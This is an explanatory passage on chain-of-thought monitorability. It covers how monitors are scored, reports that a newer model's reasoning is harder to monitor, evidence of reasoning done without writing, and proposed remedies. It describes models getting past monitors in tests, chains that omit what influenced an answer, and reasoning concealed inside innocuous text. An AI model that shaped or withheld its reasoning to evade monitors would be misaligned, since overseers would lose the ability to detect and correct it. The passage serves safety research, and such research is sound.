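A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 95% of the honest work scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, while one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 90 of 100 attempts involve cheating, a monitor that flags everything has an ordinary accuracy of 90% but scores 1 × 0 = 0. Ordinary accuracy would also change with the amount of cheating, so it would be a poor way to compare a model that cheats often with one that rarely does.

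A monitor with a good score can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. Suppose a company handles 100,000 tasks and the model misbehaves in 100 of them. The monitor that scores 0.76 catches 80 of those cases and also raises 4,995 false alarms. A monitor with the true positive and true negative rates swapped has the same score, but it catches 95 cases and raises 19,980 false alarms. Guan and colleagues report that their monitors usually had a true negative rate close to 1, so the score mostly reflects how much misbehavior they caught. But when misbehavior is rare, even a true negative rate slightly below 1 means that most alarms are false.

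With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, most of the leading models were fairly monitorable. Monitors given only the chain of thought did much better than monitors given only actions and answers, and monitors given everything generally did best. Results were weakest on a test of sycophancy, in which a model goes along with the user's view. The landlord in the previous section faced this same problem, so a monitor with the raw chain of thought may not do much better than the landlord.

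Longer chains were easier to monitor, presumably because the evidence has more chances to appear in them. Reinforcement learning did no material harm in either of the two large training runs OpenAI examined, though some researchers had expected it to make chains less readable.

To study model size, OpenAI trained a series of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and gave them all the same reinforcement learning problems. A larger network does more computation for each token, so it may need to write less to solve the same problem. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a developer can often replace a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one at higher effort. The smaller model is nearly as capable and much easier to monitor, but it takes more inference compute. OpenAI calls what the developer gives up by switching a "monitorability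 tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of the middle sizes didn't fit the pattern.

The monitor can also get more evidence by asking the model follow-up questions. OpenAI asked models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. This helped most when the original reasoning was short. The reasoning a model wrote while considering the follow-up question revealed more than its reply did.

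In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the test data and the code for the score (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Other developers can now measure their own models in the same way.

### The decline in 2026

As late as March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. That changed with GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

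Most of the drop comes from shorter chains. At medium effort, Astra writes much less than Sol and more often writes nothing, or almost nothing, before it acts. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the difference between the models mostly disappeared for long chains. It remained in some tests, including one where a patient's opinion shifts the model's answers to health questions. In that test, Astra's chain gives reasons that look independent of the patient's opinion, much as models in the hint experiments argued for an answer without mentioning the professor.

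Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of this improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In other tests, the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. Monitors that saw the whole record, as OpenAI's do when monitoring Astra in practice, generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

OpenAI also measures controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about its chain. A test might tell the model to think only in lower-case letters or to avoid certain words while solving a science problem. Low controllability is reassuring, because a model that can't shape its chain on request probably can't tailor it to a monitor either. Longer chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compares chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7%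 of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have found that recent models can sometimes get past monitors in tests. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol.

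Fewer flags could partly reflect a less revealing chain, though. In an invented example, Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 90%, while Astra misbehaves 60 times and the monitor catches 75%. Flags fall by half, from 90 to 45, but misconduct falls by only 40%. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, but *Astra is hard to monitor* makes a similar objection to the parts of OpenAI's case that depend on reading the chain.

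AISI had expected something like this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI might change. Commenting informally on the report, Taylor called the state of oversight "Not great, not terrible" and said developers could usually catch models that deliberately did bad things, but perhaps only because the problem was still in its easy stage. By December 2, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

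### How much a model can do without writing

One of those properties is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. AISI measures this with competition mathematics problems, estimating how many minutes each would take a strong student. The model must answer immediately, and its "time horizon" without a chain of thought is the estimated student time for problems it gets right half the time.

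In AISI's December report, Astra solves problems that take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技. AISI's preliminary September figures, published in OpenAI's system card, were 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. AISI warned then that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

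An independent estimate supports the general size of these figures but also shows how uncertain they are. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 tests, including mathematics, puzzles and programming. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the tests were too easy to show the limit of its ability. The researchers added ten imaginary tests of very long problems and assumed that Astra would fail them all. On the main set of short-answer tests, this assumption lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to 19. They think the true figure is probably 15 to 40 minutes but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. They had earlier forecast, using data up to April 2026, that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

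The scores on individual tests don't depend on that assumption. GPT-5.5 solved 39% of one set of competition problems without written working, and Astra solved 77%. On GPQA Diamond, they scored 64% and 89%. For comparison, o1 scored 77% on that test with a full chain of thought.

A horizon at which the model fails half the time is a poor measure of what it can do reliably. The same researchers estimate that Astra's horizon at an 80% success rate is only about a minute and a half. The model may therefore still need to write down a plan that has to work the first time, even if the plan falls well within the 40-minute horizon.

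METR's argument therefore still holds for Astra, but it covers fewer tasks, since it says a chain is informative only when the task is too hard to do silently. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside text about something else, and concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this conclusion is too comforting, because a harmful task might require written reasoning without requiring any that looks harmful. For example, a person plotting a revolution could write train times in a notebook that the secret police will read, without revealing the plot.

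### The dispute over causes

OpenAI explains the drop by saying that Astra is more intelligent and so needs to write less. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper, was at OpenAI when it released Astra. In remarks quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, he attributes the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in the network's design or to direct pressure on the chain.

OpenAI published a more detailed study in November. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain, and how well it can control the chain it writes. Ability without a chain rose as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

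perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Some changes to the network's design also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these two abilities are imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

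In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous researcher draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to do more unwritten reasoning. If this relationship is causal, the problem comes from pretraining itself, since lowering perplexity is close to the goal of pretraining, and a developer can't avoid it by following the rule about rewards.

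Critics accept that intelligence explains part of the decline but doubt that it explains all of it. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that Astra's general ability predicts a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, far below AISI's September estimate of about 30. It also notes that OpenAI's March 2026 work on controllability found that reinforcement learning reduced control over the chain, yet control has since risen sharply as OpenAI has used more reinforcement learning. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase control, which helps explain the rise but not why the effect changed direction.

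The commentary suggests other possible causes. Astra's training data may contain many discussions of how companies monitor chains of thought. The decline is also largest in tests where openly stated reasoning could count against the model, such as tests of destructive actions. OpenAI's explanation doesn't obviously predict that pattern, though these tests may also happen to need little written reasoning.

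Recurrent depth, the repeated use of some layers, is the most disputed of the suspected threats to monitoring. Suppose a network has 100 layers and repeats 40 of them three more times. Each token then gets 100 + 3 × 40 = 220 layers of computation in sequence. The original network needs a 300-token chain to perform 30,000 layers of sequential computation, while the network with repeated layers needs only about 136 tokens. The computation during the repeats produces no text for a monitor to read.

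OpenAI says that Astra uses only a little of this kind of recurrence and that the effect on monitorability so far is minimal. But some design changes did improve unwritten reasoning in OpenAI's own November study, so the concern is hard to dismiss altogether. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, has warned that using much more recurrence could destroy chain-of-thought monitoring, according to Forkast.

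The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without repeated layers and compare the results, which only OpenAI could do for Astra. If the repeated layers are mainly responsible, developers could agree to limit recurrent depth and give up some efficiency. If better pretraining is mainly responsible, stronger models will tend to be harder to monitor, and developers can at most slow the loss of monitorability or find other evidence.

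### What could replace or repair the chain

Raising the reasoning effort is the simplest fix, since much of Astra's decline disappears when its reasoning chains are long. Longer chains use more tokens and take more time, and they won't help if they still leave out what influenced the answer.

Developers could also train models to write more informative chains. That sounds like a breach of the rule against rewarding the chain, but Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that involves no monitor and no list of bad thoughts. It depends on how much the chain reveals about the model's own output, which they measure as mutual information:

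information from the chain = uncertainty before reading it − uncertainty after reading it

If an observer who has seen only the request considers four outputs equally likely, the observer has 2 bits of uncertainty. A chain that narrows the outputs to two provides 1 bit, and a chain that identifies the output provides 2. The reward is the same whether the output is good or bad, so a model gains nothing by leaving misconduct out of its chain.

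Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose chains had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on artificial documents, and monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged chains, the extra training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses. However, a monitor may be able to predict the output perfectly from a chain that leaves out its cause. If the model writes a long legal argument for keeping the deposit, a reader can tell what it will advise the landlord, but not that the landlord's opinion decided the advice.

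Researchers can also read the network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for each token. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, on activations from examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, then run it while the model works. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. Because a probe doesn't depend on the text, it could detect reasoning that the model never writes down. But it needs reliable examples to learn from, and a probe trained on staged dishonesty may not recognise real dishonesty. Taylor notes that such techniques can usually find hidden goals that researchers deliberately gave a model, which is probably easier than finding goals that nobody intended. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI relies mainly on the chain of thought and is only now investing more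 in alternatives.

Monitoring actions will remain possible whatever happens to the chain of thought, because a model can't delete a file or send a message without a tool call. OpenAI now monitors all of its customers' use of Astra with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* puts the extra computation for OpenAI's new safety monitoring at 20%. However, actions are weaker evidence of motive than reasoning is, because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model got the question wrong on purpose.

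OpenAI is pursuing several of these remedies and researching whether it can reverse models' growing control over their chains of thought. Its system card reports "real uncertainty" about whether the remedies will preserve confidence in monitoring as models improve. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

Other proposals would make developers publish more. draganover wants every leading company to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to their time horizons without a chain of thought, as OpenAI already has. Outsiders could then see whether a new model fits the trend or whether something else, such as a new design, has made it harder to monitor. Writing on law, Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that scrutiny must not be sacrificed for greater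 capability. *Astra is hard to monitor* supports binding rules if they prove necessary, because a company that accepts lower performance to keep its models readable could lose customers to one that doesn't.

Disclosure would have to include access to the reasoning as well as scores. When AISI tested Astra before its release, it found that OpenAI's interface didn't always return summaries of the reasoning. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.
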